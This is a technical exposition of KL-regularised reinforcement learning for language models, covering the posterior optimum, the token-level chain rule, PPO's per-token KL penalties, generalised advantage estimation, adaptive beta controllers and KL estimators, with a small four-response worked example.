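# Token-level KL estimators and the reading of language-model logits as soft Q-values

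## The objective, the posterior it implies, and its split into tokens

KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models. A training program samples responses from a model, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model close to a frozen reference model. Developers use these methods to make chatbots follow instructions and to train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

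The theory treats whole responses, for which the objective has an exact solution, a distribution that some researchers interpret as a Bayesian posterior. Training code works with single tokens, a limited number of samples and approximate gradients, so it may not reach that solution. Under the same theory, a model's logits are the raw scores it computes for each possible next token, and at the optimum they measure how much reward, net of the KL penalty, each token can still lead to.

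### Language models, rewards and the KL divergence

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt x and the tokens written so far make up the prefix, s_t. From the prefix the network computes a logit z_a for every token a in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s_t) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

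Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between them matter. The sampling program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of a complete response y = (y_1, …, y_T) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) · π(y_2 | s_2) · … · π(y_T | s_T)

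A language model defines a distribution over responses one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Here the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model under training is the policy, π.

The reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to a complete response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict their choices; its score serves as the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes this as the dominant method for steering language models. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a program can supply the reward instead. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) points out that the objective is the same in both cases except for the source of r.

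If the only objective is to maximise reward and one response scores highest, the best policy produces that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. The usual remedy is to penalise distance from a reference model, π_ref. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint.

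The distance is a KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over responses,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

with natural logarithms. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over responses that the policy writes, and it grows when the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses and grows when the policy has stopped producing some of them. Some papers swap the two names, among them Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the word.

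### The objective and its optimum

The standard objective uses reverse KL, with a weight β > 0:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

β sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. The prompt plays no part in the derivation, which holds separately for each x, so the formulas below leave it out.

Define a distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is one:

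π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

This is the sequence-level posterior. To see that it maximises J, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log Z + β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ). Substitute this into the objective. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, with value β log Z, and any other policy falls short of that value by β times its divergence from π*.

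Dymetman (2026) takes much the same route in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, using only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. The more common proof, which Fan writes out, adds a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative to zero. It requires that Z be finite, which holds if the reward has an upper bound, and that the policy give no probability to responses the reference model would never write. Because π* reweights π_ref, no reward, however large, can bring in a response whose reference probability is zero.

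Dymetman traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s and to Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning of 2010, and remarks that research on language models largely rediscovered it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact identity for language models and notes that an influential 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it.

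### A running example with four responses

Every formula can be checked by hand in a very small example. The vocabulary contains two tokens, A and B, and every response has exactly two tokens. The reference model is uniform, so AA, AB, BA and BB each have probability 1/4. The reward is ln 9 for AA and 0 for the other three, and β = 1.

The factor exp(r/β) is then 9 for AA and 1 for the rest, so Z = (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. This gives π*(AA) = (9/4)/3 = 0.75, and each other response has probability (1/4)/3 = 1/12. The first token is A with probability 9/12 + 1/12 = 5/6. After an A, the second token is A with probability (9/12)/(10/12) = 9/10. After a B, both tokens still have probability 1/2, because BA and BB have the same reward. One set of logits that produces this policy is ln 5 for A and 0 for B at the start, ln 9 and 0 after an A, and 0 and 0 after a B.

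The reward depends on the whole response, but the optimal policy already favours A by five to one at the first token, because choosing A keeps the reward possible. This ratio is lower than the nine to one that follows an A, since a first A may still lead to AB. A later section generalises this calculation using soft values.

Three policies illustrate the identity for J:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | J(π) | KL(π‖π*) |
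|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1/4 each) | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Always AA | 2.197 | 1.386 | 0.811 | 0.288 |
| π* | 1.648 | 0.549 | 1.099 | 0 |

In each row the last two numbers add up to ln 3 ≈ 1.099, apart from rounding. The collapsed policy that always writes AA earns the most reward but has a lower objective value than π*, because its divergence from the reference model is ln 4. Its forward KL is infinite because the reference model sometimes writes the three responses that the collapsed policy never writes. For π*, the KL is ½ ln 3 in both directions, a coincidence that arises because AA has probability 3/4 under π* and 1/4 under the reference model.

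Raising β moves the optimum toward the reference policy, and lowering it moves the optimum toward the collapsed policy. At β = 2, the factor for AA falls to 3 and π*(AA) falls to 1/2. At β = 1/2, the factor is 81 and π*(AA) rises to about 0.96. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so β and the reward scale are hard to interpret separately.

### The Bayesian reading

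The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues argue that π* is best understood as a Bayesian update. In their reading, the reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the reference model updated to take account of the reward.

Their appendix makes the evidence explicit by introducing a yes-or-no variable O, for optimality. When β = 1, O is true with probability exp(r(y)) given the response y, so the reward cannot be positive. Any reward with a maximum can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward multiplies Z by a constant and does not change π*. In the running example, subtracting ln 9 gives a reward of 0 for AA and −ln 9 for the others, so O is true with probability 1 after AA and 1/9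 otherwise. Under the uniform prior, the overall probability of O is 1/4 + (3/4)(1/9) = 1/3, and the posterior probability of AA is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, as before.

Real models have far too many responses for anyone to add up Z. Statisticians meet the same obstacle in other Bayesian problems, and one of their answers is variational inference: choose a family of tractable distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. For any policy π, Jensen's inequality gives

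log p(O = 1) ≥ E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, which is the training objective with β = 1. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), so raising the objective brings the policy closer to the posterior. The KL penalty keeps the policy from straying too far, and it is also needed for the target to be a posterior.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks. Either can fail on its own, the first through a poor reward and the second through poor optimisation. The target can also be approximated without training the policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) samples from an approximation to π* by running many copies of a frozen model in parallel, weighting each partial run by a learned estimate of the reward to come, and resampling the runs in proportion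 to their weights. With enough computation at test time, this method outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments.

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, treat the formula as an energy-based model from physics, with the reward as negative energy, and stress that its form follows from the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe fine-tuning with a KL penalty as one way, alongside prompting, to condition a pretrained model, though they doubt whether models trained with RLHF are still well described as predictors.

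The Bayesian reading is indisputable as algebra but looser as statistics, because nobody observes O. The designer picks the reward and β, and so sets the strength of the "evidence". Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices. They also concede that it does not explain why expected reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Their boldest conclusion is that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without divergence minimisation degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. This conclusion concerns which description explains more, and both descriptions have the same optimum.

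A trained model may not reach that optimum. A network with finitely many parameters may be unable to represent π*, and Fan notes that the popular algorithms optimise surrogate objectives that only approximate J.

### From whole responses to tokens

With a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of up to T tokens, there are on the order of V^T possible responses, too many to sum over when computing KL(π‖π_ref). The KL between the next-token distributions at a single prefix is a sum of only V terms. A chain rule relates the KL over responses to these next-token KLs. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the short proof in full.

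Both models factor a response into tokens, so the log-ratio of the response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

Average both sides over responses from the policy. The left side becomes KL(π‖π_ref). On the right, the term for position t depends only on the first t tokens, so whatever comes later averages out. Now hold the prefix s_t fixed and average over y_t, which the policy draws from π(· | s_t): the result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes completes the proof:

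KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t) ) ]

The sum must include the end token, because the models assign different probabilities to stopping. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) adds that the token distributions in the sum must match the ones that define the sequence distribution. Code that samples at one temperature and evaluates log-probabilities at another breaks this condition.

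For π* in the running example, the first token contributes (5/6) ln(5/3) + (1/6) ln(1/3) ≈ 0.243 to the KL. The second contributes 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368 after an A and nothing after a B. Since the first token is A with probability 5/6, the total is 0.243 + (5/6)(0.368) ≈ 0.549, which agrees with the ½ ln 3 from the sum over whole responses.

The weight 5/6 comes from the policy, and this dependence causes much of the later trouble with token-level penalties. The policy fixes the next-token distribution at every prefix, and through its earlier tokens it also fixes how often each prefix occurs. If the probability of a first A rises from 1/2 to 5/6 while the second-token distributions stay as they are in π*, the second position's contribution grows from 0.184 to 0.307. A policy can also differ greatly from the reference after some prefix without any penalty, as long as it never generates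 that prefix.

Forward KL also has a chain rule, which uses forward next-token divergences at prefixes drawn from the reference model. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) observes that the divergence direction and the prefix source can also be mixed, for instance by taking reverse divergences at reference-model prefixes. Such a mixture is a legitimate token-level loss, but the chain rule no longer equates it with the KL divergence between the two models' response distributions. In the running example, the reverse divergences at reference-model prefixes give 0.243 + (1/2)(0.368) ≈ 0.427, which is below either sequence-level KL value.

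The source of the prefixes affects training results. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate larger ones on mathematics problems. In otherwise matched comparisons, average accuracy was 1.80 points higher with the small model's own prefixes than with the larger model's, and 3.55 points higher when training sequences ran to 4,096 tokens. These experiments used imitation without a reward, so the size of the gains may not carry over to reward maximisation.

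### Gradients from samples

To improve a policy π_θ with parameters θ, an optimiser needs the gradient of an average over responses that π_θ itself generates. The samples depend on θ, and one cannot differentiate through a discrete random draw in the ordinary way. The usual solution starts from the derivative of a logarithm, ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y). For any function f that does not depend on θ,

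∇E_{y∼π}[ f(y) ] = Σ_y f(y) ∇π_θ(y) = E_{y∼π}[ f(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) ]

The vector ∇log π_θ(y) is called the score. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives several names for the resulting estimator: score-function estimator, likelihood-ratio method, and REINFORCE. It requires samples from the policy and their scores, but no derivative of f, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number. For a language model, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

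The score has mean zero, because setting f = 1 in the identity gives E[∇log π_θ(y)] = ∇Σ_y π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0. The same holds for a single token at a fixed prefix. Subtracting any constant from f therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen constant, called a baseline, reduces the noise.

Mean zero also settles what happens when f itself contains the policy, as it does here. Writing the KL divergence as an average turns J into the expected value of an adjusted reward, r(y) − β log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ). Differentiating now produces an additional term, for the direct effect of θ on the adjusted reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that this term is −β E[∇log π_θ(y)], which is zero. What remains is

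∇J = E_{y∼π}[ ( r(y) − β log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) · ∇log π_θ(y) ]

At the optimum, the adjusted reward equals β log Z for every response. In the running example, it is ln 9 − ln 3 = ln 3 for AA and 0 − ln(1/3) = ln 3 for each of the others. Because the score has mean zero, multiplying it by this constant gives an expected gradient of zero.

Let θ be the logit of A at the first position, with B's logit fixed at 0. At the uniform reference, which is not the optimum, the score is 1/2 if the first token is A and −1/2 if it is B, and the log-ratios are all zero. Only AA has a reward, so the gradient is (1/4)(ln 9)(1/2) ≈ 0.275, and gradient ascent makes A more likely at the first position.

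Training libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation: the programmer writes a formula, and the library differentiates it. To obtain the gradient above, the programmer needs the adjusted reward to act as a plain number, even though it contains π_θ. The stop-gradient operator, sg, does this. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, it returns its input unchanged, and differentiation treats the result as a constant. PyTorch's version is called detach, as *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) notes. The programmer then maximises

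sg( r(y) − β log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) ) · log π_θ(y)

on sampled responses. Tang and Munos give the corresponding expression for the KL term alone. The derivative of this surrogate is right on average, while its value is of no use as a measure of progress. For the response AA at the reference policy it equals (ln 9)(ln 1/4) ≈ −3.05, which estimates neither the reward nor the divergence. The operator is easy to forget, and forgetting it raises no error. Without sg, differentiating the same product adds the term −β · log π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y), whose average is β times the gradient of the policy's entropy. The program then optimises a different objective, one with an extra bonus for randomness.

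## How PPO-style training charges the KL penalty token by token

Most early work on RLHF used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and many training programs still follow its pattern. Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017 for problems such as robot control and video games, where an agent can receive a reward after every action. A language model usually receives a single reward, at the end of a response. But the KL penalty splits into one term per token, and PPO programs use these terms to give every token its own reward.

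In its simplest form, the procedure produces exactly the gradient of the sequence-level objective J. Most implementations add techniques that reduce noise or prevent sudden changes, and some of these can move the result away from the posterior π*.

### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes a response to each one, and the program stores each response with the log-probability of every token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an OpenAI summarisation system and documented more than 20 details of the code in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They sampled 512 responses per batch, each up to 53 tokens long, at a temperature of 0.7. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) divided the initial model's logits by the temperature before training and then sampled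 at a temperature of 1. This kept sampling and log-ratios consistent, as the chain rule requires.

The reward model scores each complete response at its end token. Its training used only the output at that position, so a response without an end token has no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues give such a response a fixed score of −1. This rule becomes part of the reward function r, so it also affects the posterior.

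The program next computes the log-probabilities of the same tokens under the reference model and subtracts them, which gives a log-ratio for each token:

ρ_t = log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t)

Both numbers have to be reproducible, so Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same network would give the same token a different probability on each pass.

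The token rewards combine the penalty and the score:

R_t = −β·ρ_t for every token before the last

R_T = r(x, y) − β·ρ_T for the last token

*Safe RLHF* (2023) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) both state this form explicitly. When the policy gives the sampled token less probability than the reference model does, ρ_t is negative, so the penalty term −β·ρ_t is positive and acts as a bonus. But the average of ρ_t over tokens drawn from the policy is never negative, because it is the next-token KL divergence. The log-ratio ρ_t is a one-sample estimate of this divergence, known as k1. Huang and colleagues plot the token rewards for one summary, where the end token receives a score of 4.50 and every other token's reward is just the KL term.

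The program then treats the token rewards as constants when it computes gradients, as the stop-gradient operator does in the surrogate for J. Researchers call this "KL in the reward."

A second network, the value network, reads a prefix s_t and outputs v(s_t), a prediction of the total token reward still to come. The program fits it by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the returns computed from the sampled responses. Huang and colleagues start the value network from a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A token's advantage is the return from that token onward minus the value network's prediction. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

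The running example shows the bookkeeping when the policy is already π* and β = 1:

| Response | R_1 | R_2 | Total from token 1 | Total from token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −0.511 | 1.609 | 1.099 | 1.609 |
| AB | −0.511 | 1.609 | 1.099 | 1.609 |
| BA | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 | 0 |
| BB | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 | 0 |

AA receives a reward of ln 9 at its last token and a KL penalty of ln 1.8 for the second A, so its total after the first A is ln 5 ≈ 1.609. AB receives no reward, but its second token is five times less probable under the policy than under the reference model, so the KL term adds ln 5. The total after a first A is therefore the same whichever token comes second, and the total from the start is the same for every response. A value network that outputs ln 3 at the start, ln 5 after an A and 0 after a B predicts every total exactly, so all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't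 change.

### Charging each token for what follows

Write G_t for the sum of the token rewards from position t to the end:

G_t = R_t + R_{t+1} + … + R_T = r(x, y) − β·(ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T)

This is the return from token t. It includes the full score but only the log-ratios from token t onward. The gradient of J, by contrast, multiplies the score function of the whole response by that response's adjusted reward, which includes all the log-ratios.

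The two agree on average. The adjusted reward is the sum of all R_k, and the score function of the response is the sum of all ∇log π(y_t | s_t), so their product contains one term for each pair (k, t). When k is smaller than t, the prefix s_t already determines R_k. With the prefix fixed, R_k is a constant and the token's score function has mean zero, so the pair contributes nothing. Removing all such pairs leaves

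∇J = E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t G_t · ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that dropping the past tokens reduces the variance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also analyse log-ratios in the reward in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, but they model the whole response as a single action, so their proof does not cover how the penalty is divided among tokens.

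A token's penalty should include the later log-ratios because the token influences which prefixes come next. Under π*, there is further KL at the second token only if the first token is A, and G_1 includes that KL.

Subtracting the baseline v(s_t) from G_t does not change the expected gradient, because v(s_t) depends only on the prefix. The gradient estimate is therefore exact on average if the samples come from the current policy, every later reward counts in full, and the value network is used only as a baseline.

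### An imperfect value network

Full returns are noisy. In a response of several hundred tokens, G_1 contains several hundred random log-ratios, most of which have little to do with the first token. PPO programs usually reduce this noise with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which replaces part of the observed future with the value network's predictions. For each token the program computes a one-step surprise and then a weighted sum of the surprises from that token onward:

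δ_t = R_t + γ·v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + … + (γλ)^{T−t}·δ_T

The value after the last token is zero. Both γ, the discount factor, and λ lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, collecting the terms gives

Â_t = −v(s_t) + Σ_l λ^l · [ R_{t+l} + (1 − λ)·v(s_{t+l+1}) ]

where l counts the tokens ahead, from 0 to T − t. At λ = 1 the predictions inside the sum vanish and Â_t is simply G_t − v(s_t). Below 1, a reward that arrives l tokens later counts directly with weight λ^l, and predictions fill in the rest. These predictions concern prefixes that already contain y_t. They differ from one choice of y_t to another, so their errors do not average out as a baseline's errors do. If the network overrates the prefixes that follow a certain token, the update will favour that token.

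*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes λ as controlling the trade-off between bias and variance, with no bias and high variance at λ = 1, and high bias and low variance at λ = 0. An exact value network would remove the bias at every λ.

To measure the error in the running example, let the policy equal the uniform reference model and let the value network output 0 for every prefix. The only non-zero token reward is then the ln 9 at the end of AA, and the true gradient for the logit of a first A is 0.275, as before. GAE multiplies the ln 9 by λ when crediting the first token, so the estimated gradient is 0.275·λ on average, which is 0.261 at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 0. At λ = 0, the policy therefore receives no signal that a first A keeps the reward possible.

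With λ = 0.95, the final score's direct weight in the first token's training signal shrinks as the response gets longer. It is 0.95 for a two-token response, 0.95^52 ≈ 0.07 for 53 tokens, and about 8 × 10⁻¹² for 500. At 500 tokens, nearly all the information about the score in that signal has to come from the value network.

The weight on later KL penalties falls at the same rate, halving about every 14 tokens. If a value network predicted the expected score perfectly but ignored future KL penalties, the updates would treat the reward correctly, but each token's update would count later divergence only over a window of roughly 20 tokens. The value network therefore has to predict both the score and the future KL penalties, although it is often initialized from a reward model that was trained to predict only scores.

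Huang and colleagues found that a reward model's outputs before the end token were a limited predictor of the final score. They were almost always negative, whatever that score was, because the model's training had given them no meaning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), another study of PPO implementations, trains the value network for a while before the policy starts to change. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to the value network. Other methods, including GRPO, have no value network. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and usually places its KL term in the loss.

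Papers differ in their choice of λ. Huang and colleagues use 0.95, as does *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which trained a model to reason. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a PPO run at λ = 1, which removes this source of bias but leaves the noise.

### Discounting

In robotics and games, programmers often set γ to about 0.99, which makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. A language model's score arrives at the end of the response, so this discount shrinks the score's weight for earlier tokens. For a token 500 steps before the score, that weight is less than one per cent of its full value (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007), but the token's own log-ratio still counts in full. Relative to the score, the penalty on that token is therefore about 150 times as strong as β suggests, while the penalty on the last token of the same response has its ordinary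 strength.

A better value network cannot fix this, because the network learns to predict discounted totals, and discounting changes the optimal policy. In the running example, with γ exaggerated to 1/2, the second token is unaffected, and the expected total after a first A is still ln 5. At the first token that total is halved, so the optimal odds of A over B fall from 5 to √5 ≈ 2.24, and the probability of a first A falls from 0.83 to 0.69.

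Brown and colleagues point out that the token-level and whole-response views of the problem are equivalent when there is no discount (γ = 1), and almost all published settings use this value. Ziegler and colleagues, the InstructGPT team and Huang and colleagues all used it, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* calls it common practice.

### Clipped updates

Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several optimisation steps on each batch. To keep these steps from going too far, it compares the policy with π_old, a snapshot of the policy that wrote the responses:

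w_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

For each token, the optimiser maximises the smaller of w_t·Â_t and clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â_t, where clip limits w_t to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. ε is usually 0.2. At the first update w_t = 1 for every token, and the derivative is Â_t·∇log π(y_t | s_t), the ordinary policy gradient. Once a token with a positive advantage is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was in the snapshot, its term is constant, so its gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. If a token's probability has moved opposite to the direction its advantage favours, clipping does not remove its gradient.

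Suppose the policy in the running example starts from the reference model. The incentive to favour a first A stops when its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and resumes with the next batch. If the policy never overshoots each batch's limit, it needs at least three batches to reach 5/6.

Liu and colleagues note that clipping acts on the reward and the KL penalty together, because the penalty is part of the advantage. A token beyond the clipping limit contributes no gradient from either, so the sum over the remaining tokens is no longer the gradient of J. After the first update on a batch, the samples also come from a slightly older policy, a problem covered in a later section. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch. The InstructGPT team made one pass, but split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and updated the policy after each part.

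At π*, with an exact value network and no discount, every δ_t is zero for every response, so clipping and the choice of λ have no effect. Both can slow or distort the policy's progress toward π*, but unlike discounting, they do not push the policy away once it is there.

Clipping also makes it easy to confuse two KL divergences. It limits how far the policy moves from the snapshot, which the program replaces at every step, but not how far it moves from the reference model, π_ref. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a PPO loss that records approx_kl, the average drop in log-probability from the snapshot to the updated policy. approx_kl can stay close to zero throughout a run while the divergence from π_ref keeps growing.

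### Controllers that change β

With a fixed β, the final KL results from training and is not set directly. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds at β = 0.05. Two of the runs with the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, ended at KL values of around 50 and 85, so the penalty subtracted only about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their reward. Both achieved a higher objective than the other runs of that size, yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. For the best 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figure was nearly 80%. The problem was the reward rather than the optimiser, as the smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time.

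Ziegler and colleagues had met the same scatter in 2019. Runs with the same β but different seeds ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. Their remedy was a controller that adjusts β toward a target KL:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

If the measured KL is too high, β rises, and if it is too low, β falls. The clip limits each change to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when they trained a model to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment. (A nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms.)

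A controller of this kind changes the posterior that the policy is trained towards, because each β has its own. The posterior keeps changing until β settles, and the designer doesn't know the final one until then. In the running example, the posteriors for β = 2, 1 and 1/2 have KLs of 0.144, 0.549 and 1.193 from the reference model. A KL target of 0.549 therefore leads to β = 1, if the policy keeps up with the changes in β. No policy that favours AA can have a KL above ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so with a target of 1.5 the controller would lower β indefinitely and the policy would collapse onto AA.

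Holding the KL fixed is still useful because the designer no longer has to know the scale of the reward model. If every reward doubles, the controller settles at twice the β and arrives at the same posterior.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that most recent implementations have abandoned adaptive control of the KL coefficient β. It uses a fixed β of 0.05, or 0.0325 with its largest reward models. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) still used the adaptive controller in TRL, a widely used training library, with starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4. The paper discarded every run that finished above a KL of 20, because high KL tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward.

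### How the practice developed

The penalty came to language models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a default behaviour. Shah and colleagues credit its first use on sequence models to *Sequence Tutor* (2016), in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained recurrent networks to compose melodies and to write the chemical strings of drug-like molecules. Their objective was r/c − KL, where the constant c plays the role of β. They split it into one term per token, equal to the reward divided by c, plus the token's log-probability under the original network, minus its log-probability under the new one.

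They optimised it with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each possible action, since PPO did not yet exist. They also tried a simpler version that left out the last term and only rewarded tokens for being probable under the original network. Without that term, the optimal policy is deterministic, so the term is needed to keep the output varied.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to chatbots, using recorded conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models. Its formula for a token's value adds up the rewards and log-ratios from that token to the end of the sequence. The practice of counting later rewards and log-ratios toward a token's value therefore predates RLHF with PPO.

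Later that year, Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with PPO, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used the penalty because it works as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the goal in their style tasks, where the raters judged style and the KL term had to preserve coherence and topic.

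The InstructGPT team adopted the per-token penalty in 2022 with β = 0.02, and later programmers mainly followed their account. Liu and colleagues remark that the penalty came without a formal justification. OpenAI also trained the models it named InstructGPT on ordinary text during PPO, with a weight of 27.8 on that part of the gradient, to keep their performance on standard language benchmarks from dropping. This adds a term to the objective, so even a perfect optimiser would not have brought those models to π*.

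Later projects used the same basic method but changed the strength of the KL penalty. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same γ of 1 and the same clipping range as Huang and colleagues, but set β to 0.001, one-fiftieth of their value.

Current libraries offer the per-token penalty as one option among several. *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on that library, describes a KL penalty at each token as part of standard PPO training. According to Shah and colleagues, OpenRLHF users who want plain log-ratios in the reward should select the k1 estimator and leave the KL loss option unset. In verl, another popular library, users should set `use_kl_in_reward` to true and `kl_penalty` to "kl", the library's name for the plain log-ratio. The verl run in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* used a fixed β of 0.001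 with γ and λ both at 1, so each advantage included every later reward at full weight.

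## Estimating the size of the KL from sampled tokens

The per-token penalty, the controllers that adjust β and comparisons between runs all rely on an estimate of the KL between the policy and the reference model. Programs usually compute this estimate from tokens sampled from the policy, using one of three formulas called k1, k2 and k3. All three come from Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short post on Schulman's website. This section covers only how well they measure the KL. An estimator that measures it well can still produce a poor gradient, which the next section covers.

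### Why programs estimate

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so a program compares the two models at sampled prefixes. At each prefix, it can either compute the next-token KL exactly or estimate it from the one token the policy drew.

The exact sum needs little extra arithmetic, because both models already compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, but it needs a lot of memory. In an example from *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), the logits at one position take up 303,872 bytes, or two bytes for each of about 152,000 tokens. At that rate, 512 responses of 1,000 tokens each would need about 156 gigabytes for one model's logits, and the KL requires two models. An estimate from the sampled token needs only one log-probability per model at each position. According to *OPRD* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, memory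 for the sampled-token method grows with batch size times response length, and the exact method multiplies this by the vocabulary size.

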